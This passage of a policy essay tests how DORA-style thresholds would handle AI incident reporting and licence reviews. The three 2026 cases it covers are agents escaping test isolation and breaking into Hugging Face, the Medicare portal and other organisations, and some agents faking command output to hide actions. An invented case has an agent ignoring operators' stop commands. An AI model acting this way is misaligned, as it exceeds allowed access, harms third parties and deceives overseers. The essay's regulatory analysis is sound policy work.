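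There is little data for doing so. Gomez and colleagues report that only 214 of more than 750 entries in the AI Incident Database had annotations under one of the main harm taxonomies when researchers reviewed them in 2024. In MIT's work, language models and people disagreed on 20% of severity ratings.

Nuclear safety rules suggest a way to avoid some of these problems. Countries must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of an accident if radioactive material could cross a border, however severe the accident is at home. The seven-level scale for nuclear events is used to inform the public, not to determine who must report. An AI regulator could likewise require a quick report based on a few observable facts and leave the severity score until investigators know more.

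### Why duration, numbers and cost were left out

Three of DORA's criteria do not appear separately in the framework. Gomez and colleagues treat the number of people affected as part of severity, and duration as part of both severity and irreversibility. They count financial loss as a category of harm but reject a separate threshold for it, because that would exclude harms that don't cost money.

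That objection holds for a single harm cutoff, but an AI rule could make cost one of several thresholds, as DORA does, without excluding psychological harm or violations of rights.

Including the number of people affected and the duration in the severity score avoids counting one long failure twice. However, developers can often measure both early, and this approach hides them in a score that depends on judgement. A developer may know by the evening that a faulty model gave dangerous advice to 40,000 users over nine hours, but it could take weeks to establish whether this amounts to a "serious, potentially lasting impact", as the framework describes level 4.

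The case for leaving out intent is stronger. Assessors rarely know an attacker's motives in the first hours, and a country must notify the WHO of a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. The framework's trigger for leaked weights applies even if an employee copied them by mistake, whereas DORA's stand-alone trigger requires "malicious" access.

### Four faults in the existing laws

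After comparing their framework with the EU AI Act and SB 53, Gomez and colleagues identify four features that lead regulators to miss incidents:

- The laws usually require confirmed harm, even when the developer can see the danger but not the consequences.
- They assess incidents one at a time and miss harm that builds up over many small ones.
- Some legal terms are impossible to test quickly.
- They assume that every incident is a distinct event with a beginning and an end.

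They want a potential harm to trigger an immediate response only when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. A theft of model weights is one such case. They also argue for mandatory reporting, because the company that can see the danger has the least incentive to reveal it.

Their main example of an untestable term is the EU's "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply it, a developer would have to list those obligations, decide what infringes each one, and identify signs of infringement that it could find in its own data. They recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance and trying them on real cases.

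They want a standard between the EU's vague "serious" and California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They chose the five-level scale, but for psychological harm they would like guidance comparable to DORA's thresholds or the WHO's clinical severity scales. DORA shows that a regulator can set moderate thresholds for several kinds of harm. However, emotional dependence is harder to measure because it has no agreed unit, while banks already count their clients and money.

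Gomez and colleagues accept that the definitions and data must come first, and suggest interim triggers based on what developers can already observe, such as model behaviour. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary of the project, proposes starting with working definitions "even if imperfect" and refining them through use. That seems sensible if the regulator publishes any changes to the definitions, since otherwise a rise in reports could reflect a new definition.

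### Harm without a start or an end

The psychological harm case has no identifiable start or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Milder forms appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. These figures don't measure how many people the chatbots harmed.

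If such a condition counts as an incident, the question about spread would always have the same answer, because people use these models all over the world. The case would stay escalated forever, and officials would soon ignore it. If it doesn't count, nobody would have to report that it is getting worse.

Gomez and colleagues propose treating it the way financial regulators treat fraud. Banks lose some money to fraud all the time, so the useful warning is a loss outside the expected range. The Bank of England similarly makes firms set "impact tolerances", which mark the point at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. For AI, the regulator and developers would take three steps:

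1. Agree on common categories of harm.
2. Measure them continuously instead of publishing occasional studies.
3. Decide which changes are reportable, such as a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase, or a high rate in one group of users.

The paper itself shows the need for common categories. It describes the OpenAI figure as covering psychosis and mania in one place, adds suicidal thoughts in another, and also adds emotional dependence in a third. Until someone sets a common standard, each developer in effect decides for itself how much of this harm is normal.

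The tolerance could apply to the rate or to the number of people affected, and the choice can change the result. If a service with 100 million weekly users has a rate of 0.07%, 70,000 people are affected. If its users double and the rate stays the same, the number rises to 140,000. A tolerance for the rate would not capture this increase, but growth in users alone could breach a tolerance for the number. DORA uses both a rate and a number for clients, and an AI regulator could do the same.

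Comparing each month with the one before can also miss a slow rise. If a developer must report any month in which the rate is more than 10% higher than the month before, and the rate rises by 2% every month, the developer never has to report, although the rate doubles in three years. Comparing each month with a fixed starting year would catch the rise, but it would also penalise a developer that gets better at detecting troubled users, because its rate would go up even if the number of such users had not changed. The regulator would therefore need to know when a developer changes its detection method, and ideally would have the developer run the old and new methods side by side for a few months.

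## DORA's rule applied to the AI incidents of 2026

Gomez and colleagues borrowed DORA's way of grouping related incidents but not its count of two thresholds, so their test doesn't show how the count would work for AI. The table below translates DORA's rule for AI, criterion by criterion, to try it on three incidents from 2026. The translation is an illustration, not a published proposal, and its figures are either DORA's own or invented.

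| DORA | Translation for AI | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Critical services (entry condition) | Safeguards on dangerous capabilities | A safeguard on a dangerous capability fails |
| Malicious access (stand-alone trigger) | Unauthorised access by the model or to it | A model gets into another organisation's systems, or someone gets at a model's weights, without permission |
| Clients, counterparts, transactions | Users and outside parties harmed | More than 10% of a service's users, more than 100,000 users, or at least ten outside people or organisations |
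| Reputation | Reputation | Press coverage or repeated complaints |
| Duration and downtime | Time undetected or uncontained | More than 24 hours |
| Geographical spread | Countries or organisations reached | At least two, not counting the developer and its home country |
| Data losses | Data losses, including stolen weights | Harm to data that matters to its owner, or any copying of weights |
| Economic impact | Costs to everyone affected | More than €100,000 |

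As under DORA, an incident is reportable if it meets the entry condition and either the stand-alone trigger or two of the six thresholds. Unauthorised access also meets the entry condition, as a malicious intrusion does at a bank.

### Three cases of agents breaking in

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents escaped this environment, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

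Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had found no tampering with public models or datasets but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had used accounts on four other services, two of which they only read. They had also broken into a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

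METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in unauthorised cooperation and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the damage from the investigation, so the figures on harm come from the two companies involved.

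The Medicare case happened earlier but became public later. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

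Anthropic disclosed the third case on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

### Three tests on the same facts

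"Unknown" means that these facts are not enough to decide the answer. The last two rows show only whether an incident fits the legal wording, not whether the law applied to that company or country.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Yes | Yes, through the access | Yes |
| Unauthorised access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users and outside parties harmed | Unknown | No | Unknown |
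| Reputation | Yes | Yes, from 24 September | Yes |
| Time undetected or uncontained | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Countries or organisations reached | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data losses | Yes | Probably not | Unknown |
| Costs | Unknown, probably yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Thresholds known to be met | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Translated DORA rule** | **Reportable** | **Reportable** | **Reportable** |
| **SB 53's figures** (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion) | **Almost certainly not** | **No** | **Almost certainly not** |
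| **EU definition of a serious incident** | **Unknown** | **Probably not** | **Unknown** |

Under the AI Act, the answer for Hugging Face depends on whether the agents saw personal data and whether stolen data and rebuilt servers amount to "serious harm to property". If the agents saw personal data, the incident may have infringed data protection duties, which protect a fundamental right in the EU. The same questions arise for the three organisations in the Anthropic case. The Act might not apply to these cases, though, because it largely exempts research and testing before a model is on the market.

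California's law also requires a developer to report certain kinds of deception by its model, even if the incident doesn't meet the law's numerical thresholds. In more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, agents had faked the output of commands. The law's exception for tests of deception may not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking. But the fakes were easy to spot, and the investigators found that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. OpenAI could therefore argue that the deception did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A regulator could reply that it did, because the agents hid their actions during a real break-in.

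Under the translated rule, the access trigger alone makes all three incidents reportable, however many thresholds they meet. Without that trigger, the Hugging Face break-in and the Anthropic incident would still be reportable, though one of the two thresholds the Anthropic incident meets is press coverage. The Medicare intrusion would have become reportable only on 24 September, after the Australian government had announced it.

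These three cases are also a poor sample for testing the count. All are break-ins that the public knows about because someone disclosed them. None resembles the kind of incident for which two moderate thresholds might matter, such as a faulty model that gives bad medical advice to many users for a day.

### Which criteria translate well

Of the six thresholds, time undetected is probably the best fit. A bank's customers notice an outage within minutes, whereas the Medicare intrusion took about an hour and nobody seems to have noticed it for weeks. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after searching old test and training runs. The intrusion lasted far less than 24 hours but went unnoticed for far longer than that.

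The start of the Hugging Face incident is harder to determine. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, an agent first got unintended internet access on 26 May, and the break-in at Hugging Face started on 11 July. A security alert exposed the activity on 19 July. Depending on the starting point, the incident lasted 68, 54 or 8 days. All three are well over 24 hours, so the choice doesn't affect the result here, but it would in a closer case.

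It is also unclear whether the incident was "undetected" for all of that time. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related internal outage in July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The translated criterion therefore includes "uncontained", so that a developer whose staff saw a problem and left it running doesn't get a shorter duration for having seen it.

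DORA's data-loss criterion also translates well. DORA already counts data as compromised when an unauthorised person has only seen or copied it, as happens when someone steals a model's weights. Under the translated rule, any copying of weights meets the criterion, because a developer that still has its own copy could otherwise claim that the theft hadn't hurt its business.

The access trigger works if the regulator drops the word "malicious". Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted these break-ins, and the agents were trying to complete tasks. Keeping the word would give a developer that doesn't want to report an easy excuse, even though one could call an agent's behaviour malicious. Without the word, however, the trigger also covers trivial cases.

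DORA's rule on recurring incidents would be useful to both developers and regulators. In June and July, OpenAI's agents twice got past access controls while looking for answers, and OpenAI also found that agents had got into a few accounts on other services during other tests. If these incidents share an apparent root cause, OpenAI could report them together, and the regulator would see a pattern instead of several minor incidents.

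### Which criteria translate badly

Press coverage is a weak criterion for AI incidents like these because it depends on disclosure. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) appeared on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI had emailed the Australian government and more than three months after the intrusion. Bank customers who can't log in will complain even if the bank says nothing. But if an agent reads someone's files, the developer may be the only one who knows, and it can avoid meeting the threshold by not telling anyone.

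DORA's absolute threshold of 100,000 affected clients is on the wrong scale for ChatGPT. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users is about 500,000 people implies roughly 700 million users. The threshold would then be one user in 7,000, and a chatbot that large probably has faults of that size all the time. DORA's 10% threshold doesn't work for break-ins, because the people harmed may never have used the product. Hugging Face and Medicare were not affected as OpenAI's customers, so there is no total from which to calculate 10%. The translated rule's figure of ten outside parties is a guess.

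Counting countries is no more informative, since nearly every fault in a popular chatbot crosses a border. For break-ins, counting organisations works better. The agents reached Hugging Face, the application on Modal and the accounts on other services, which suggests more than a one-off. In the Medicare case they also contacted three other Australian government websites, but the deputy prime minister said those contacts appeared normal, so those websites don't count. It isn't obvious how to count a platform, because Hugging Face stores the work of many organisations and a break-in there could count as affecting one organisation or thousands.

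The cost criterion is hard to apply to AI incidents because organisations other than the developer bear much of the cost. In the Hugging Face case, the victim rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists, and OpenAI doesn't know how much that cost. OpenAI had costs too, including delayed training runs. The combined total almost certainly passed the €100,000 threshold, but neither company's account gives a figure. A developer applying this criterion in the first hours would have to ask the organisations its model had attacked, if it knew who they were.

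The entry condition needs rewording. A developer can list its models' dangerous capabilities in advance, much as a bank lists its critical functions, and it has the same reason to keep the list short. But "a safeguard fails" doesn't describe what happened at OpenAI very well. The company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to find out what the models could do, and it was the isolation of the test environment that failed. In the Medicare case, it isn't clear that any safeguard failed, because the agent had fewer safeguards to begin with. A better condition would be that a model with a dangerous capability operated without an effective safeguard, whatever the reason.

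Under DORA, the firm that suffers the damage reports it. In an AI break-in, the victim sees the harm and the developer sees the agents, and for several days in July neither company had all the information. A duty on developers alone would have produced no report before 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. By then Hugging Face had already told the public and the police. It could at least have told a regulator that an AI agent was breaking into companies, and the regulator could then have asked the developers to check their own systems.

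### Dangers that DORA's criteria do not measure

DORA's rule is written for incidents that end. Downtime stops when the bank restores the service and clears the backlog, and the rule has no criterion for irreversible damage. Gomez and colleagues split recovery into four layers: containing the incident, regaining control, restoring the technical systems, and restoring society to its earlier state. The Hugging Face incident seems recoverable on the first three. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the main model away, and Hugging Face rebuilt its servers. But no one can be sure of deleting every copy of a private dataset that was briefly public.

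Stolen weights are a much worse case, because the thief can run the model for years without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The translated rule correctly makes the theft reportable through the access trigger. But on the list of thresholds, the theft counts the same as the loss of one important spreadsheet, so a regulator that used the count to decide which reports to read first would be badly misled.

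The rule's other gap is that it can miss cases where a model gives dangerous help. Suppose a safeguard fails and a chatbot spends twenty minutes giving a user expert advice on making a pathogen more infectious. The developer notices ten hours later and fixes the safeguard. The user had an ordinary account, so there was no unauthorised access. Nobody has complained, no data is missing, the fix cost €5,000, and no harm has occurred yet. The incident meets the entry condition but none of the six thresholds.

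If the user does make something, the developer may never learn of it, as with stolen weights. So waiting for better estimates doesn't help here, though it does help a bank that doesn't yet know its costs.

### One invented case missed, one overreported

Suppose a chip factory rents an AI agent to adjust its machines. The developer has listed control of industrial equipment as a dangerous capability, so a human must approve each change. The approval step fails, and the agent runs the machines far outside their limits. For 40 minutes it ignores the operators' commands to stop. It destroys equipment worth $1.2 billion, but nobody is hurt.

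The agent had permission to use the machines, so the access trigger doesn't apply. The accident harmed one company in one country, lasted less than an hour and affected no data. It meets only the cost threshold, so it isn't reportable under the translated rule. The €5 million payment delay is a smaller example of the same problem. SB 53's figures do cover the accident, because the damage exceeds $1 billion and the agent evaded its user's control.

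A $1.2 billion accident would probably be in the newspapers by the end of the week, which would meet a second threshold. But the developer's duty to report would then depend on a journalist finding out first.

The translated rule can also make the opposite error. Suppose someone asks a web agent when the local swimming pool opens. The agent tries a few addresses on the pool's website and finds an unlisted staff page with no password. It reads the cleaning rota, finds the opening hours and answers the question. The agent had no permission to be on that page and could have copied what was there. The translated rule makes this reportable within 24 hours, while SB 53's figures and the EU definition would not.

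If millions of people use such agents, this could happen thousands of times a day. BaFin had the same worry about phishing under DORA, and the ESAs responded by deciding that phishing of single customers usually isn't an incident. An AI regulator would need a similar exclusion.

### Adjustments

The chip factory incident is a reason to add a severity trigger that is sufficient on its own. It could apply when an incident has caused, or is likely to cause, ten deaths or serious injuries or €10 million in damage to other people's property. These figures are illustrative and much lower than California's. The old payment rule shows the risk of setting such a trigger too low, because large banks reached its €5 million threshold very easily. But that threshold measured delayed payments, most of which eventually arrive. A regulator would want to know about nearly all AI incidents that do €10 million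 in damage.

The swimming pool case shows that the access trigger should be narrower. In the Medicare case, the agent got around a portal that had refused it access, whereas the pool's staff page was open to anyone. If the trigger required a model to get around a control that had blocked it, such as a password or a denied request, it would still cover all the features that alarmed the Australian government but exclude the cleaning rota. It is also easier to check in a log whether a model got around a control than whether its access was malicious.

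The trigger should probably also cover the developer's own systems, as DORA's covers the bank's. Agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services by 26 June and knocked it out on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. With a 24-hour deadline, a report would have been due by 6 July, five days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The version of the rule above, which covers only other organisations' systems, would have required a report by 21 July, the day OpenAI went public anyway.

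This extension would lead to more reports of trivial incidents. OpenAI says that agents often take shortcuts in tests, such as finding the answer on a public website, and its review of past behaviour covered "billions" of runs. If one run in a million were reportable, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Incidents inside the developer's own systems would therefore need a higher reporting threshold, such as a model with a dangerous capability escaping its isolation or obtaining administrator rights. The developer should also be able to report a series of incidents together.

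Dangerous help and stolen weights need separate triggers. Gomez and colleagues' list of immediate escalation conditions is a reasonable starting point, and would make the pathogen conversation reportable on the day the developer noticed it. Reputation could be dropped as a criterion, leaving five thresholds to count. The severity trigger would then matter more, because press coverage could no longer help incidents like the one at the chip factory qualify as major.

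Finally, the clock should start when anyone responsible at the developer has good reason to think an incident has happened. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August and emailed the government on 10 September, four weeks after a report would have been due under a 24-hour deadline. In the Hugging Face case, a report would have been due in late May, about six weeks before the attack, if the clock had started when one team saw the agents' unauthorised internet access and if this kind of escape met the trigger.

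The regulator also needs someone to receive the report. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found it about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

| Case | Translated rule | With the adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Reportable, by 21 July | Reportable, by 6 July or earlier |
| Medicare portal | Reportable | Reportable |
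| Anthropic's tests | Reportable | Reportable, if the models got around a control |
| Pathogen advice (invented) | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Chip factory (invented) | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Swimming pool (invented) | Reportable | Not reportable |

The adjusted rule does well on these cases partly because the adjustments were based on them. A rule that fits one set of incidents may not fit others as well, and one of the ESAs' candidate rules worked perfectly only on the payment data. To find out whether the adjusted rule works more widely, someone would have to test it on incidents that weren't used to design it, including the ordinary failures that developers don't publish.

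The Medicare case did so little harm that whether it should be reportable is a matter of judgement. Australia's government evidently thinks it should be. On 10 November it announced a regulator for frontier AI companies and "mandatory" reporting of AI security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behavior or cyber incidents", according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The legislation is due in 2027. A harm cutoff would have excluded the incident that prompted these measures. But "misaligned behavior" without a threshold could cover the swimming pool case and much else, so the drafters will have to decide which unwanted actions by an agent are worth reporting.

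## Using a threshold to open a licence review

A bank that classifies an incident as major has to write three reports, but an AI developer whose incident opens a licence review could lose the right to sell its main product. A threshold that works for reports may therefore work badly for opening reviews, because false alarms would do more harm and the company would have more reason to call an incident minor.

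### What follows a DORA report

After a firm reports an incident, the supervisor may send it guidance or ask how it fixed the problem. Firms face penalties for breaking DORA's rules, for example by not reporting, but not simply for having an incident. DORA also doesn't make a major incident a ground for withdrawing a firm's authorisation. Supervisors decide whether to withdraw it under the separate laws that license banks, insurers and other firms. Under those laws, an incident can be evidence that a bank no longer has adequate controls, but its classification as "major" doesn't by itself determine the decision.

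The European Supervisory Authorities publish only anonymised totals, so the public can't see which firms had a bad year. The authorities judge the sector's resilience by how well firms detect and contain incidents, not by how many they report. A licence review after every major incident would work against this approach, because a bank with good monitoring might face more reviews than a careless one. Banks averaged 0.57 major incidents each in 2025, so at that rate the average bank would face a review about every 21 months.

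Suppose AI developers record 200 incidents in a year, and four of them warrant a licence review. A rule flags all four and 10% of the others, or about 24 in total. If a flag leads to a report, the regulator reads about 20 reports it didn't need. If it leads to a review, there are about 20 unjustified reviews, and customers may leave a developer before the regulator clears it. Raising the threshold would reduce these false flags, but it could also cause the rule to miss incidents that warrant a review. That is more harmful than missing a report, because it can leave a dangerous model on the market.

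### Why a company might stay silent

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and distinguishes systems meant for learning from systems meant to hold companies accountable. Few systems do both, because the two goals often need opposite designs. For example, companies will volunteer less to a regulator that can fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems.

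The example concerns voluntary reports, and a legal duty leaves a company less choice about whether to report. But a company that classifies its own incidents also decides whether the duty applies, so it keeps much of that choice.

A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive not to report could be. A developer that earns $12 billion a year from one model would lose about $1 billion in revenue from a 30-day suspension. If it thinks a report has a one in ten chance of leading to such a suspension, its expected loss from reporting is about $100 million. California's maximum penalty for not reporting is $1 million per violation, so even if the state were certain to find out, the developer would lose less by staying silent, leaving aside lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

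### Proposals that link incidents to a licence or a shutdown

The New York State Assembly's *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025), a bill, would require a licence for "high-risk" AI systems. It covers much more than frontier AI, including credit scoring and medical diagnosis. The secretary of state could suspend or revoke a licence on several grounds, the first being that "the licensee has not complied with reporting requirements". Others include any violation of the act, and any fact that would clearly have justified refusing the licence originally. The severity of an incident is not itself a ground, although a bad enough incident could reveal a fact that would have justified refusal.

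The secretary could also suspend a licence for up to 30 days without a hearing for "good cause", where there is a "substantial risk of public harm", or if so many people might copy a system's source code that nobody could control its use.

Licensees would have to notify the state when a system "fails to operate as intended for any significant period of time". A period counts as significant if the malfunction harmed someone or could have. Even a one-second fault would therefore qualify if it could have hurt someone, although the rule appears to combine duration and harm.

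The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would create a shutdown power without a licence. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system after any of four "covered incidents":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Unintended conduct by the system causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
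- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Companies would have to report the same four incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Read literally, the last category would cover very minor events. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug has arguably pursued an unintended goal.

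Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), separates the two purposes. Its list of reportable incidents resembles California's, but it includes theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would need a written finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" and uses California's figures of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The figures apply to foreseeable harm, so the Secretary could act before it happens. The bill would license the independent organisations that check the largest developers, but not the developers themselves.

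Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a different kind of trigger. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk to national security. An incident is then "any event which weakens a claim" in that argument. The developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency, which could coordinate containment and require safety improvements. Ortega doesn't propose a licence, but this definition would suit a licence review. If a regulator grants a licence because it believes certain claims, an event that undermines them is a good reason to review the licence, whether or not anyone was hurt.

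| Proposal | Trigger for government action | Form of the trigger | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York licensing bill | Failure to report, other violations, or facts that would have justified a refusal | List, no figures | Suspension or revocation of the licence |
| New York licensing bill, emergency power | Good cause, or a substantial risk of public harm or of uncontrolled copying | List, no figures | Suspension for up to 30 days |
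| AI Kill Switch Act | Any of four incidents | List, one item with figures | Restriction or shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Single standard with figures for expected harm | Suspension or restriction of a model |
| Ortega | Any event that weakens a safety claim | Single standard, no figures | Containment and required improvements |

None of them counts criteria the way DORA does.

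### Whether such a licence exists

Neither the US nor the EU requires a licence to train or deploy a frontier model. The New York bill is in committee, with its latest action on 7 January 2026, according to Legilist's *A 3356*. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in a House committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the FRONTIER Act as a proposal too. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what they will do about AI as "as yet unclear".

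The US government can already restrict some models without a licensing law. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, the AI Kill Switch Act's sponsors said that the Department of Commerce had used export controls to limit access to two Anthropic models because of their cyber capabilities. By that account, the models' capabilities prompted the restrictions, rather than an incident.

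### One threshold or two

Using the same threshold for reports and reviews makes the rules easier to write and learn. Regulators can also act on a report at once, without arguing again over whether the incident is serious enough. But the threshold has to be a compromise, because regulators want to learn from small failures and companies don't want those failures to put their business at risk. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a low threshold and relies on the Secretary to respond in proportion.

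With two thresholds, the regulator can check the flagged incidents before it opens any licence reviews. In the example with 200 incidents, it would examine the 24 reports and apply a stricter test. If that test keeps the four serious incidents and wrongly passes 10% of the other 20, the regulator opens six reviews, four of them justified. This takes longer, and the stricter test might also miss one of the four serious incidents.

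The payment rule that preceded DORA had two levels, but both led to the same report. A licensing law could keep both levels and give each a different consequence. Meeting three criteria at the lower level would require a report, and meeting one at the higher level would open a review. The escalate, alert or discard scheme already varies the consequence by incident, and its "alert" outcome could correspond to a report without a review.

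Ortega's trigger could also serve as the higher threshold, but it may not be much higher than the lower one. If a developer has promised that its test environments are isolated, the Hugging Face break-in would open a review. The invented conversation about a pathogen would also open one, because it shows that a safeguard failed. Each promise would expose a developer to more reviews, so developers would have a reason to promise little. To prevent this, the regulator would have to prescribe the claims that every developer must make. It would also have to decide how much an event must weaken a claim to open a review.

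### Who classifies the incident

The developer usually has the logs and learns of an incident first. A regulator that classified every incident itself would need access to those logs and enough staff to read them, and it would often be slow, but it would have no revenue at stake in the classification.

The developer could report a short list of facts, such as whether a model got around an access control, and the regulator could decide whether they justify a review. The AI Kill Switch Act works roughly this way, since the company reports the incident but the Secretary determines whether a covered incident has occurred. This split avoids only part of the conflict, because the developer still controls which facts it looks for.

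Staying silent about an incident is riskier when other people can report it. Wei and Heim describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration collects reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. One study estimated that 91% of these collisions are reported. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. In an AI break-in, the attacked company could similarly report the incident or add information.

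### Automatic reviews or discretion

An automatic review is predictable, and it protects the regulator from pressure to spare a politically connected company. It also subjects a harmless incident that crosses the threshold to the same review as a dangerous one. Letting the regulator decide case by case avoids that, but two developers with the same incident may get different treatment. The regulator may also hesitate to act against a model that hospitals or power companies depend on.

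Crossing the threshold can automatically open a review, with the outcome left to judgement. The rules could instead require the regulator to either open a review or explain in writing why it won't. The FRONTIER Act would be stricter with verification organisations. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if the models it checked turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. A similar defence for developers would reward those who report a weakness early.

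Emergency suspensions need discretion because nobody has time for a full review, so the safeguards have to come afterwards. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The order stays in force while the Secretary considers the request, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to court within 60 days of the order. New York's 30-day limit is simpler but may be too short to investigate a complicated failure.

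### Fixed or adjustable numbers

Developers can plan around a threshold with fixed numbers, and nobody can lobby an agency to change them. But an agency can revise adjustable numbers after seeing the first reports, which matters because nobody has good data on AI incidents yet.

Both federal bills let officials adjust which companies and models the rules cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, the agency may raise the coverage thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, and this power doesn't extend to the Act's casualty and damage figures. The agency must review the coverage thresholds at least every two years and give 180 days' notice of a change. Regulators already notice overreporting more easily than underreporting, so a similar power to raise but not lower incident thresholds would probably lead to fewer and fewer reports.

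New York's bill would allow more, because the department could add new grounds for suspending a licence by regulation. That is useful if a new danger appears, but a company could then have its licence suspended for something that wasn't a ground when it applied. One compromise is to let the regulator adjust the reporting threshold and leave the review threshold to the legislature. But the legislature would then have to set the review threshold with the least evidence to go on.

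### Ways to stay below the threshold

The ESAs' first-year data contain no clear evidence that firms gamed the thresholds. The missing cost figures look suspicious, but firms had already reported those incidents and had little to gain by leaving the figures out. Signs of gaming would mostly be in the incidents that firms didn't report. A licence review would also give developers a much stronger motive to game the threshold than DORA gives banks.

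If a faulty model causes four deaths in each of three cities, the developer could treat the deaths as three incidents, each below the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of ten deaths. DORA's rule on recurring incidents leaves firms to describe the cause, but an AI regulator could group incidents that involve the same model and the same failed safeguard. If a review instead depends on the number of reports, for example if the third report in a year opens one, developers will want to combine incidents, so each report should list the separate events.

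A developer can avoid a damage threshold by not asking the victims what they lost, or by choosing the lowest plausible figure. Suppose the threshold is $100 million and the damage is somewhere between $50 million and $130 million. The regulator could use the upper figure to decide whether the developer must report, and the midpoint, $90 million, to decide whether to open a review. The developer would then have to report but wouldn't face a review yet. If the developer has no estimate after, say, 72 hours, the regulator could treat the threshold as met until the developer shows otherwise.

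A developer could make an incident look smaller by changing how it counts the people affected. If a chatbot's health feature gives dangerous advice, the developer could report the people affected as a share of all the app's users instead of the feature's users. It could also count only people who complained, or leave out patients whose doctors used the chatbot. A licence could settle this in advance by naming each service and defining who counts as affected.

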